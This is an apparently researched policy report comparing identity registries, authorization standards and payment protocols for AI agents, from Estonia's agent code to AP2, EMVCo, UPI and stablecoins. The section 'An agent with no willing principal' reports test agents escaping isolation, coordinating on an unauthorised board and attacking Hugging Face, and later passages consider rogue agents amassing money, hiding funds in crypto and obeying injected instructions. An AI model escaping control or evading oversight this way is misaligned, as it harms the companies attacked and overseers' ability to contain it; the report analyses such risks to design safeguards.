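Estonia's plan to give AI agents digital identities narrowed as it moved through the government. In June 2026, the prime minister backed identities for agents that act for people, companies or organisations, according to the Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026). A principal would be able to limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, or making payments up to a set amount. By October, the draft law allowed only individuals to register, with one agent each, as Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports. The government would see how this worked before going further.

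This leaves out companies, whose dealings with accountants are among the best examples of what Estonia's delegation records can do. The one-agent limit also fits poorly with a code meant to serve all of a person's agents. If officials apply the limit literally, someone who uses one agent for taxes and another for travel will have to choose between them.

The Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости reported in *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) that the ministry allowed 12 days for comments on the draft. Cybernetica, a technology company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments, which called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry approved it by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government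 body to approve it.

Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign that is as strong as the ID card or its phone-based equivalents. If its protection were weaker and its owner gave it broad authority, an attacker could use the agent to reach the owner's affairs. Ilves's comparison of a code to an address helps explain this objection, since a second code would identify the agent without protecting it.

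Providing that lock is difficult. An Estonian ID card holds a private key, and the owner enters a PIN to use it, which shows that the owner is present and agrees. An agent that works overnight needs to use a key while its owner is away. If the owner gives it the PIN, anyone who hijacks the agent can sign as the owner. A separate key with narrower powers would limit the damage, but every office that accepted it would have to check those powers correctly. Cybernetica knows this problem well because it developed the cryptography behind Smart-ID, one of the phone apps Estonians use to log in. It might also gain business if the law required stronger authentication, but that does not make Ansper's objection wrong.

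The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents identities of their own. Her reply addresses the fear that Estonia was about to give software legal rights, but it doesn't answer Ansper. The plan she described is also more modest than the official digital identities the prime minister announced in June. Daily Baltic reports that Vahtras justified state involvement with the example of people who give their card details to an agent that buys flights. An agent code would not protect those details, because that requires a payment service that can refuse a charge.

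The label would still let a tax office tell an honest person's agent from the person. The office could then send unusual filings back for confirmation, and the owner could later show that a machine had made a mistake. But the label would do little against an attacker who had stolen the owner's ordinary login, because the attacker would have no reason to use the agent code.

On 12 November 2026, Estonia's cabinet approved a bill to create a code for AI agents. The bill would amend the Public Information Act, according to *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). Its stated purpose is to distinguish a person's actions from an agent's and to keep the agent's actions safe, controllable and linked to a particular person (Деловые ведомости, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026). Supporters called the plan bold, and critics called it a publicity stunt. Parliament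 has to pass the bill before it becomes law.

#### The other half of the Estonian system

*Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a separate project in which Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) plans to work out how public offices that receive an agent's requests should verify whom it represents and what it may do. The project distinguishes between reading information, taking an action and giving a legally binding signature. An agent allowed to look up a building file, for example, would not automatically be allowed to submit an application. The authority will test its approach on one public service.

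The project has a budget of €1 million and runs from May 2026 to April 2028. If the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, passes the bill quickly, Estonians could have agent codes long before the authority finishes working out how offices should check them. Eesti.ai, the wider programme that includes the agent code, received €10.98 million in the 2026 supplementary budget, according to the Riigikogu, but this also covers projects such as training people to use AI.

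RIA argues that without public involvement, public services could come to depend on foreign proprietary systems or split into systems that do not work together. The argument is strongest for agents that deal with the state, which has to check their authority anyway. A Tallinn shop has less reason to use the code. Estonia also has the unusual advantages of a universal personal code and years of experience with digital delegation. A country without them would have to develop both before it could copy the cheap final step.

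### Identifiers that hide the principal's name

Estonia's approach records the link between agent and person in a state register, while Hadfield and colleagues would record it in registries run by third parties. Their design came out of an August 2026 workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, regulators and standards bodies. It has four parts, which a traveller's agent might use as follows.

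The traveller first registers the agent and accepts legal responsibility for it. The registry then issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. "Pairwise" usually means the agent shows each party a different identifier. OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard, describes one way to compute such identifiers, by hashing the other party's name with the user's account number and a secret value. The airline might see 7F3A and the hotel C218. The airline and hotel cannot tell from the identifiers that they share a customer, but the registry can.

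The registry also holds a profile of the agent. Hadfield and colleagues want every profile to name the principal, record what the agent may do and who approved it, and include a "bill of materials" listing the underlying models, the evaluations they have undergone and the company that supplies the agent. Other fields could vary by industry and might include a short description of what the agent is trying to achieve. A complete profile would therefore contain evidence on all four questions, although the usefulness of the list of evaluations depends on how good those evaluations are.

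The party dealing with an agent decides how much identification to ask for. A café taking a coffee order can ignore identity, an airline can confirm that the identifier is valid, and a bank can request the principal's name and proof of authority before it moves a large sum. Rules could require more from agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. The agent's owner also has some control, because the agent may have to permit a query before the registry answers it.

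A neutral third party can hold the most sensitive data in escrow and release all or part of the record through due process if the agent causes harm. Escrow is an optional addition to the basic design, in which other parties send tracing requests to the registry.

Pairwise identifiers make it harder for sellers to warn each other. If an agent cheats 100 sellers out of $20 each, it appears under 100 different identifiers, so a seller who publishes the one it saw doesn't help the others. Only the registry can see that the complaints concern one agent, so it would have to collect complaints and act on them. The registry's operator could also build a record of a traveller's movements if every airline and hotel asked it about every booking, just as certificate authorities could once see which websites people visited. A signed credential that sellers can check for themselves would reduce this risk.

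### Who would run, pay for and supervise the registries

Hadfield and colleagues would begin with voluntary adoption by industry, using existing and proposed standards. They do not settle who would run, fund or supervise the registries, though these choices would largely determine whether the registries worked.

If principals pay the registry, it has the same reason to be lenient as telephone carriers do. Banks and sellers would want stricter checks, but if they paid, a small shop might not be able to afford the fees. AI developers could pay for registries as part of their product. A developer that also ran the registry would decide how to treat complaints about its own agents and could obstruct a rival's agents.

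The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for companies and other organisations, shows how different bodies can share these jobs. When the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators struggled to add up what firms owed one another, partly because databases recorded the same firm under different names. The G20 governments then backed a common code. Competing issuers check each applicant against official records and charge for registration and annual renewal. A nonprofit foundation, GLEIF, accredits the issuers and publishes the records for free, and a committee of financial regulators oversees the foundation. Governments also created much of the demand. Since 2018, for example, EU rules have barred investment firms from carrying out many trades for organisations without an LEI.

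The LEI identifies organisations, not their software. GLEIF also has a cryptographic version, the vLEI, which lets a company prove that a particular person holds a role there, such as chief executive. A company could in principle give its purchasing agent a similar proof, and a supplier anywhere in the world could then check whose agent it was. The supplier would still not know which of the company's agents it was dealing with or how well the agent worked. The system is also of little use to private individuals, such as travellers, because they can't get an LEI for their personal affairs. Many firms let their LEI lapse when they don't immediately need it, so even a registry that regulators supervise contains old information.

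A registry system for agents could divide the work as the LEI system does. Several companies would enrol principals, a nonprofit would accredit those companies, and public authorities would supervise the nonprofit. This would be consortium provision under public rules. It would fill most of the gaps in the workshop's design but would need the public supervision that the workshop's participants hoped to start without.

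### Existing standards in the United States

NIST has taken an approach that combines public and private work. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed in February 2026 to show organisations how to identify agents with standards that already exist. Consider an agent that manages an employee's calendar. Booth and colleagues list several standards that could govern its access:

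- **SPIFFE** gives each running program its own cryptographic identity. A companion program, SPIRE, checks what is running and where before it issues one, and the identity can expire within an hour. Each copy of an agent can therefore have a separate identity without a permanent entry in a registry.
- **OAuth** lets the employee approve access to one calendar. The calendar service gives the agent a token that works for that calendar, so the agent never sees the employee's password.
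- **OpenID Connect** builds on OAuth and confirms which employee gave the approval.
- **SCIM** creates and removes accounts across many systems, so a company that retires an agent can withdraw its access everywhere at once.

These standards can establish which agent is acting, for whom and with what permission, but not whether it is trustworthy. An agent with a valid token may still obey a malicious instruction in a meeting invitation. OAuth works best when a program's needs are predictable. Booth and colleagues ask how to give an agent the least access necessary when nobody can fully foresee what it will do. Approving everything in advance gives the agent too much access, while approving each step leads users to click by reflex, as NIST warns. The concept paper also asks whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task.

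Industry groups maintain most of these standards, and companies sell products that use them. The NCCoE would use commercially available products to build an example in its laboratory and publish a guide that anyone could follow. Public money would pay for knowledge that no single company has enough reason to produce. The government would not own a registry or require anyone to take part. This approach costs little and lets companies replace a standard when a better one appears.

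The main weakness of NIST's first effort is its narrow scope. Booth and colleagues deal first with agents inside organisations, such as office assistants, security tools and software development agents. They leave out external agents from untrusted sources, such as a stranger's agent booking a flight, although later work could cover agents that serve individuals or the public. An employer can control both the agent and the systems it uses, but an airline that receives such a booking controls only its own side.

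The comment period ended on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on 10 November, reports that NIST received over 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration project as planned. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still calls it a potential project. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".) The centre has published a summary of the comments and opened an online collection of resources, and it now takes feedback continuously. During those months, companies were choosing their own systems for agents.

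In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer for the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system that would include agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). The US government had no single system for identifying agents across its agencies, and Cossa's office planned to start testing tools that autumn. Government networks have been moving to "zero trust", a security approach that gives every user and device as little access as possible. Cossa argued that agents reverse this, because people give them everything they need to work independently. His proposal concerns the government's own networks, where the state is both principal and provider, so it is not a plan to register the public's agents.

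### European identity wallets

The European Union is building a public identity system for people and organisations, and it could also be useful to agents. A 2024 law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that stores credentials and lets its user prove one fact, such as being over 18, without revealing other personal details.

A business version of the wallets was already in preparation in June 2026, according to Euractiv's *Estonia to give digital identities to AI agents*. Euractiv asked the European Commission whether it planned to extend the wallets to agents and received no immediate answer.

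A person could use a wallet to sign a delegation that the agent carries. The document would show whose agent it was and what it was allowed to do, without requiring a new public register of agents. Giving the agent control of the wallet would be riskier, because the design relies on people approving what they disclose. The European and Estonian approaches also differ in privacy. Estonian offices can match their records because they use the same code for a person, whereas a wallet can give each office only the facts it needs.

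### An agent with no willing principal

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents carried out the attack, which OpenAI had not directed them to do.

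Neither an Estonian code nor a pseudonymous identifier would have prevented the attack, because agents that exploit security flaws do not present identification. If banks and cloud companies refused agents that lacked a pseudonymous identifier, though, an escaped agent would find it harder to open an account or rent more computers. The standards that NIST is studying could help developers control access to their own systems. A developer that gives every test agent a short-lived identity can see in its logs which agents were active and cut off their access to those systems, but it cannot withdraw access that the agents have stolen elsewhere.

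A missing identifier is a useful warning only when most honest agents have identifiers. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 agents are malicious and none of those 100 register. If half of the honest agents register, nearly 50,000 honest ones remain unregistered, and only 0.2 per cent of unregistered agents are malicious. A seller who refused all unregistered agents would mostly turn away honest customers. If 99.9 per cent of honest agents register, only about 100 remain unregistered, and an unregistered agent is as likely to be malicious as honest. Voluntary registration may never reach that level, which is the best argument for making it compulsory for risky transactions.

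Malicious agents would also try to register. They could steal another agent's key, so that a trace led to the victim. Their operators could also pay a stranger to act as principal. The stranger might not know what the agent was doing and might have no money to compensate anyone it harmed, though the name in the registry would still give investigators somewhere to start.

### A dissident's agent

The same records can endanger people who have good reason to hide. A journalist in an authoritarian country, for example, might use an agent to rent a server and publish evidence of corruption. A register like Estonia's would be dangerous there because it is meant to let the authorities check on whose behalf an agent acts. Estonia's own plan is less threatening, because people choose whether to register and can challenge officials in independent courts. Another government could copy the register without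 those protections.

Pseudonymous identifiers would hide the journalist's name from the company that rents out the server, but not necessarily from the government, which could treat the article as a harm and get a court order to open the escrow. Due process would be a weak safeguard if the courts applied it poorly. The journalist would be safer with a registry abroad if it refused such orders and the server company accepted its identifiers.

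European wallets would offer a journalist some protection, because the law allows pseudonyms where nothing requires a person's legal identity. NIST's project would have little effect on the journalist, because it focuses on agents inside organisations, where the employer is supposed to know who is responsible for each agent.

As a further safeguard, the proposal by Hadfield and colleagues would require no identification for low-risk actions, just as people can pay cash without showing a passport. This helps the journalist only if sellers accept unidentified agents, and they will have less reason to do so as registration becomes more common. Widespread registration helps to expose malicious agents, but it would also make the journalist's agent stand out.

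### A foreign agent

If a Brazilian tourist's agent tries to book a hotel room in Tallinn, Estonia's register can't help the hotel identify the agent, because the tourist has no Estonian code. Estonia's e-Residency programme gives foreigners a personal code and a digital ID card. The country could let e-residents register agents too, but few tourists would apply for e-Residency to book a room.

European wallets work across the EU because public services in each member state have to accept wallets from the others, but they would not cover the Brazilian. The LEI has the widest geographical reach, but it would help only if the agent belonged to a travel company. NIST has chosen to leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which excludes this case for now.

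Private registries could serve customers anywhere, so they are the most promising option for the tourist. But the hotel would have to know whether a Brazilian registry checks its customers properly. If the hotel didn't recognise the registry, it might give its checks little weight, as American telephone carriers do with many calls from abroad. Registries could avoid this by accepting one another's checks, but then the hotel would have to rely on even the least careful registry in the group.

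Enforcement would be even slower. If the agent made fifty false bookings, the hotel might need a Brazilian court to open the escrow, and requests between countries' legal systems often take months. The hotel has little reason to start that process over a €100 room when it can protect itself more cheaply by asking the agent to pay in advance.

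## Who carries an agent's payments

A hotel that demands payment in advance from a stranger's agent protects itself but puts the guest at risk, because the guest has to recover the money if the agent booked the wrong week or the hotel does not exist. Online payment systems are designed for a person who sees the price and clicks "buy". When an agent pays, the system instead needs proof of what the user authorised and a spending limit that the agent cannot exceed. The user also needs a way to dispute a charge, and somebody has to bear the loss when a purchase goes wrong.

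By late 2026, payment companies had published detailed designs for the proof and the limit. They had done much less about disputes and losses, which still depend on rules that lawmakers and card networks wrote for people.

### A purchase under Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods. A credential provider, such as a bank or digital wallet, holds the user's payment details. The merchant sells the goods, and a payment processor collects the money for the merchant. The fifth role is the "trusted surface", a screen where the user approves what the agent may do. It must run on ordinary code without a language model, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. One company can fill several roles.

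The user gives permission through two signed mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how much it may spend. Each starts as an "open" mandate that sets limits. The agent later adds a "closed" mandate for one purchase.

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to buy a return flight for up to $450 and then goes to bed.

| Step | Who signs | Who checks |
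|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts open mandates, and the trusted surface displays them | The traveller, after a fingerprint or similar test | The traveller |
| The airline offers a ticket for $400 | The airline signs the offer | The agent |
| The agent writes closed mandates for this ticket | The agent | The companies in the next three steps |
| The agent asks the credential provider for a payment token | – | The credential provider, and sometimes the card network, compares the price and seller with the traveller's limits |
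| The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the airline | – | The airline compares the order with its offer and the traveller's conditions |
| The airline starts the payment | – | The processor confirms that the token covers this ticket |
| The agent receives two receipts | The processor signs one for the payment, and the airline signs one for the order | Anyone who later handles a dispute |

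Both closed mandates include a hash of the airline's signed offer, so the agent cannot use approval for one ticket to pay for another. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them would also need the agent's private key to use them. Because the traveller has signed a limit rather than an exact fare, the agent could still accept a rise from $400 to $440.

AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the part of the specification that covers money, lets users restrict the price, the sellers, the dates, the number of purchases and the total budget. The sample transaction is a $199 purchase from one named shop, with a $200 limit and a permission that expires after an hour.

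The airline does not need to see the payment mandate, so it need not learn that the traveller would have paid $450. This protection is weaker if the airline acts as its own payment processor, which AP2 allows, because the processor sees the limit. The airline could then remember that limit the next time the traveller's agent asks for a fare.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol focuses on an earlier step in the sale. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a key that Visa lists. This check confirms that Visa has approved the agent, whereas AP2's mandates show what a user has allowed.

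### Where the specification stops

AP2 lets an agent's developer sign the open mandates in the user's place. Banks and merchants then rely on a list of trusted developers. In a dispute over what the traveller approved, the main evidence would come from the company whose agent may have made the mistake. Whoever maintains the list would decide which developers' agents could pay this way.

Budgets are harder to enforce than limits on a single purchase, because somebody has to add up the spending. Suppose a user allows an agent to spend $300 a month on groceries, and the agent spends $200 on each of two cards from different banks. Each bank sees only $200, although the agent has spent $400. AP2 tells agents not to reuse an open mandate until they learn that the previous attempt failed, with exceptions for repeat purchases, but a hijacked agent could ignore that instruction. The companies that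 check the mandates therefore have to catch the overspending, and in this case neither bank has enough information to do so.

The early draft of the specification also uses inconsistent units for price limits, which could cost users money. *Payment Mandate* defines the limits in cents, and one example writes $200 as 20000. Another example writes a limit as 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. Software that read 20000 as dollars would let the agent spend $20,000 instead of $200.

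The largest gap concerns liability. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* raises the question of whether the user, developer, merchant, card issuer or payment company should be liable for a fraudulent or mistaken purchase. The protocol provides signed evidence to help payment networks decide, but leaves others to set the dispute procedure and the retention period for the evidence.

That evidence could count against the user. If the agent buys a $400 ticket for the wrong month, and the signed conditions did not specify dates, every signature is still valid. The airline can prove it sold what the agent ordered, and the credential provider can prove the price was within the limit. Without those records, the user might have persuaded a bank to reverse the charge.

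### Who votes on the industry's rules

In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents the transfer as a way to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a compatible system it developed with Google for recording what users have authorised. According to the FIDO Alliance (2026), members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group that will develop both. Members at three of the FIDO Alliance's four membership levels can take part in working groups, but only those at two levels can vote in them. Only Board members decide the organisation's strategy and which new groups to create.

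EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards behind chip cards, has proposed a remedy for the budget problem. Its draft framework, open for comment until 30 September 2026, introduces "Intent Services", shared records of what a consumer has authorised. The two banks in the grocery example could check the same record before approving a payment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* uses a similar $300 budget to show how a purchase can break a user's instructions even though the card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. The operator of such a service could see people's shopping instructions across many banks and shops, so access would need strict limits. EMVCo may later add ways to identify agents and mark the payments they make.

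Six card networks own EMVCo: American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. Each appoints two people to the board, and EMVCo (2020) says no single member can control its direction. Merchants, banks and technology companies can join a board of advisers, which votes on whether a specification is ready to publish. John Drechny, head of a merchants' group, told the trade magazine Digital Transactions that the advisers' meetings let merchants voice opinions but do not bind EMVCo or its owners. CMSPI's *State of the Industry Report* (2025) also criticises the balance of power. CMSPI is a consultancy that advises merchants on payment costs, so it has a stake in the matter.

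Merchants have even less say over how networks use the specifications. EMVCo does not require anyone to adopt them. Each network decides what to require from the banks and merchants that handle its cards, and sets its fee rules separately.

On 10 September, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa (2026) announced a third effort, which aims to make their checks on agents compatible. Ant International runs Alipay+, which connects digital wallets in many countries. The three companies want to trace each agent to a verified person or business, agree on security tests, and monitor agents' transactions continuously. An agent developer might then avoid repeating the same checks for each network. But each network will still do its own verification and make its own decisions, so one network's approval will not oblige another to accept an agent. The announcement contains no voting rules. The work covers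 payments in Singapore (The Next Web, *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*). It will run through BuildFin.ai, a platform that Singapore's central bank convenes, and will build on the bank's framework for safeguards in agent finance.

Rain, which issues cards backed by stablecoins, formed the Agentic Payments Alliance in August. Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The alliance plans to test standards, publish research and lobby on regulation. Rain (2026) promised that the alliance's 26 founding members would run it collectively, but they had not yet written a charter. Rain's chief executive, Farooq Malik, argued that no single company should decide how agents transact and that regulators should take part, but the founding members include no regulator or consumer group.

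| Effort | Who decides | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO Alliance | The Board decides strategy, and two levels of membership vote in working groups | Attend general meetings or, at some levels, join working groups |
| EMVCo | Six card networks, with two board seats each | Vote as advisers on whether a specification is ready |
| Ant, Mastercard and Visa | Each network, for itself | Singapore's central bank convenes the platform |
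| Agentic Payments Alliance | 26 founding members, under a charter they had yet to write | Ask to join |

Visa and Mastercard take part in all four. They understand card fraud better than almost anyone, and a standard they refused to use would be little use for card payments. But they also compete with other ways for agents to pay. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued Visa, accusing it of illegally monopolising debit card processing. A group that the two networks influence may be slow to support a cheaper payment method.

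### What India's UPI costs

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money directly between bank accounts within seconds. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a nonprofit company, runs the central system, while banks and private companies provide the apps. The Reserve Bank of India and the country's banks set up NPCI in 2008. Banks own most of it, and the Reserve Bank regulates it. UPI is therefore consortium provision under public rules, but the public role is unusually strong. Government-owned banks are among NPCI's main shareholders, and in January 2020 the government abolished UPI's most important price, the fee merchants paid on ordinary payments.

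*When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (Seth, 2026) cites NPCI figures of 24.51 billion transactions worth 29.82 trillion rupees in August 2026, an average of about 1,217 rupees (roughly $13) each.

| | UPI | Visa |
|---|---|---|
| Payments per day | 791 million (August 2026) | About 705 million (year to September 2025) |
| Merchant's fee on a $400 sale | None for an ordinary payment from a bank account | About $9.40 at the average US rate for credit cards in 2024 |
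| Who sets the main fee | The Indian government | Visa, within legal limits in some countries |
| Who owns the operator | Mostly banks | Stock market investors |
| Where people can use it | Mainly India | More than 200 countries and territories |

The periods differ, and August 2026 was a record month for UPI, so the two systems are closer in size than the table suggests. UPI's figures also include transfers between friends. Still, UPI shows that a system that charges merchants nothing can match the largest card network in volume. Regulation can also lower fees without public ownership. Since 2015 the European Union has capped the part of the fee that goes to the cardholder's bank at 0.2 per cent for consumer debit cards and 0.3 per cent for consumer credit cards. On a $400 credit card sale, that part cannot exceed $1.20.

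Free payments still cost money to process. In 2025 the Payments Council of India, an industry group, put the yearly cost at about 100 billion rupees, while the government had set aside 15 billion rupees in subsidies for the previous financial year. The council wanted to bring back fees for large merchants, so it had a reason to choose a high estimate. Agents could worsen the shortfall by splitting one weekly shop into twenty small orders, since each order adds to the operating cost but brings in no fee. Card networks, by contrast, earn more when agents buy more, so they have an incentive to encourage these purchases.

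A single operator is also a single point of failure. UPI stopped working properly for several hours on 12 April 2025 after banks' software flooded it with requests to check whether payments had gone through. NPCI later limited these requests. Agents that check a payment every few seconds could cause the same kind of failure.

UPI's structure has not prevented concentration among the apps. PhonePe and Google Pay handle about four-fifths of UPI payments. NPCI announced in 2020 that no app should process more than 30 per cent, then repeatedly postponed the deadline for companies above that share to comply. If most people end up paying through one or two agents, a neutral payment system would not by itself give competing agents a fair chance.

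### India's pilot and its pause

In October 2025, NPCI, OpenAI and the Indian payments company Razorpay began a pilot that let people pay by UPI inside ChatGPT. The online grocer Bigbasket was among the first merchants. The pilot used Reserve Pay, which sets aside money in a customer's account for a specific merchant (Onmanorama, 2025).

NPCI then prepared a wider framework, the Unified Agent Protocol. Reuters' *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026) reported on 1 September that the protocol would let agents make small payments without approval each time, and that NPCI would probably unveil it the following week. *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) says it would build on two existing tools. UPI Circle lets an account holder delegate payments to a second user, which could be an agent. Reserve Pay limits spending to an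 amount set aside in advance. Banks currently let customers set aside up to $105, or about 10,000 rupees, for up to 90 days, although NPCI might change these figures for agents.

The $105 limit on each reserved sum would stop an agent from buying a $400 flight, but it would cover about eight average-sized UPI payments, or five weeks of groceries at 2,000 rupees a week. If the agent failed completely, the customer would lose at most $105 from each reserved sum. The bank enforces the limit, so it holds even if the agent ignores its instructions.

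On 11 September, Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reported that NPCI had paused the protocol while it worked on user protection, governance standards and who would be liable if an agent went rogue. NPCI could stop the launch for the whole network because it runs UPI's central system. Card networks can also pause their own products, but Visa cannot pause Mastercard's, and neither can stop developers who use stablecoins.

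The pause protects users from an untested system but delays a cheap alternative to cards. NPCI has commercial and political reasons to continue. Its chief executive, Dilip Asbe, expects AI to help UPI grow from 750 million transactions a day to a billion, partly through fraud detection and voice sign-up in several languages (Stan, 2026, *India's payments chief says AI will drive UPI*).

UPI and AP2 could also work together. AP2 already includes UPI as a payment method in one of its examples, and its roadmap includes UPI and Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. If the two were combined, the user's permission would follow a protocol that companies designed, and the money would move through a system under public rules.

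### Public systems elsewhere

Brazil's central bank owns and operates Pix, which makes it a purer case of public provision than UPI. Individuals generally pay nothing to use it. The central bank required the country's larger banks to join when it launched Pix in 2020, and in 2024 the system handled more than 60 billion payments. The central bank also requires banks to follow a common procedure for returning money to fraud victims, although a bank can recover only what remains in the accounts it traces.

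The US Federal Reserve has operated FedNow, an instant payment system between banks, since 2023. Banks can choose whether to join. FedNow payments are final, so a bank that let agents use it would have to enforce the customer's limits before sending the money. The European Central Bank is preparing a digital euro, which it could issue in 2029 if EU lawmakers approve it. Agents could pay through either of these public systems, but both would need an added way to record and check what a user had authorised.

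Singapore's central bank has convened private companies around a common framework for safeguards. This is cheaper than running a new payment network and still lets the bank influence the design. Its influence is limited to firms that need its approval or want to operate in Singapore, so a developer elsewhere can ignore the framework.

### Payments in stablecoins

The state has the least control over agents that pay in stablecoins. Under x402, a payment protocol developed by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, an agent requests a web page or data, and the server replies with a price. The agent signs a transfer and repeats the request. The server, or a service it uses, checks the signature and records the transfer on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and the server then delivers what the agent requested. No bank has to approve the payment, and the agent needs no account with the seller.

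This solves the problem of high card fees on small payments. A common US price for processing an online card payment is 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents, which would leave the seller 2 cents from a 33-cent sale.

Card companies have responded by entering the same market. In June 2026, Mastercard launched a service for small, frequent payments between machines, which works with both cards and stablecoins. Weiss (2026) reports that Mastercard also bought the stablecoin company BVNK for up to $1.8 billion. Mastercard promises guaranteed settlement, which protects the seller but does not provide a refund to a buyer whose agent has paid for useless data.

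Governments have some control over stablecoins, but it is weak. A 2025 US law, which takes effect by January 2027, requires issuers to hold reserves and to be able to freeze tokens under a lawful order from a court or agency. Large issuers already freeze some addresses. The law regulates issuers more closely than payments, so it does not give buyers the right to reverse a bad purchase. AP2 includes a sample purchase that uses x402. Using the two together would add proof and a spending limit to a stablecoin payment, but there would still be no bank that could return the money.

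### Should agents have less access to money?

The new protocols standardise individual payments, but Hadfield and colleagues argue that they leave another danger unaddressed. A criminal could tell agents to accumulate as much money as possible, and the agents might do so faster than regulators could respond. In the future, agents might do this without being told to. Hadfield and colleagues propose making agents pass compliance checks before they can transact, restricting the kinds of transactions they can make, and setting procedures for freezing rogue agents' accounts.

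The limits would have to apply to each principal, because agents are easy to copy. If every agent could spend $105, someone with 1,000 agents could spend $105,000. Banks would therefore need to know which agents shared a principal. They would also need a quick way for honest customers to appeal if a bank froze their accounts by mistake.

Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which are easy to start using, require no proof of identity, and make payments irreversible. An agent that a bank has refused could earn tokens for online work and store them in a hidden wallet. The restriction would then have made the agent's activity harder for authorities to see.

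This objection is strongest against a near-total ban. To pay rent, wages or an electricity bill, an agent usually has to convert its tokens into ordinary money, and regulated exchanges can check who their customers are. Stablecoin issuers can also freeze tokens. But an agent can already buy data and computing with stablecoins, which may be all that a rogue agent needs to keep running.

As an alternative to much wider identity checks, Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers train agents to avoid cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it. This would cost little and would probably prevent some accidents. It would not stop criminals from training or modifying an agent to ignore the rule, and it conflicts with the purpose of x402, which is to let agents pay without asking. Developers could resolve that conflict by treating one general permission as an explicit instruction,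 but the safeguard would then achieve little.

A moderate policy would keep small payments easy and increase the checks as the sums grow. India's $105 cap works roughly this way. Honest users would have little reason to leave the banking system over small purchases, and principals moving large sums would have to prove their identity.

### How card users won the right to dispute a charge

In the late 1960s, American banks posted tens of millions of credit cards to people who had not asked for them. Thieves stole cards from the mail, and people received bills for cards they had never seen. In 1970 Congress banned unsolicited cards and limited a customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50.

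The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 lets credit card customers challenge billing errors, including charges for goods that never arrived. The customer's written complaint must reach the card issuer within 60 days after it sends the bill, and the issuer must resolve the complaint within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days. The customer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. A 1978 law gave debit card users weaker protection. Card networks went beyond the legal minimum by adding their own procedures for taking money back from merchants. Around 2000, when they wanted people to feel safe shopping online, they also began promising that customers would pay nothing for most unauthorised charges.

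These laws fit agents poorly because they depend on whether somebody authorised the charge. US credit card rules treat a use as unauthorised if the person who made it lacked actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder did not benefit. A user who gives a card to an agent has given it some authority. The debit card rules are harsher, because customers who hand their card or password to another person are generally liable for that person's transfers until they tell the bank to stop allowing them. A court might read the rules differently for agents, since software is not a person, but customers cannot count on that.

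Britain has shown that lawmakers can protect people who authorised a payment by mistake. Scam victims there often lost their money if they had made the bank transfer themselves. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most of them, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a reason to prevent fraud. A comparable rule for agents could split losses between the credential provider and the agent's developer.

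Refunds would raise the price of agent payments. If one purchase in 1,000 went wrong and each mistake cost $400, full compensation would add 40 cents to each purchase. If one in 20 went wrong, compensation would add $20, more than twice the typical card fee on a $400 flight. Chan and colleagues' warning about easy reversal also applies, because users who always got their money back would have less reason to set careful limits.

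A narrower law could treat any charge outside the user's signed limits as unauthorised and make the company that approved it prove otherwise. That would cost honest companies little, since their systems should refuse such charges anyway. It is harder to decide who should pay for mistakes within the limits. The developer can usually best prevent them and should pay at least part of the cost, but the user should pay some of it if the instructions were vague. The law would also have to specify how long companies must keep the signed mandates, because a customer who complains near the end of the 60 days will still need them as evidence.

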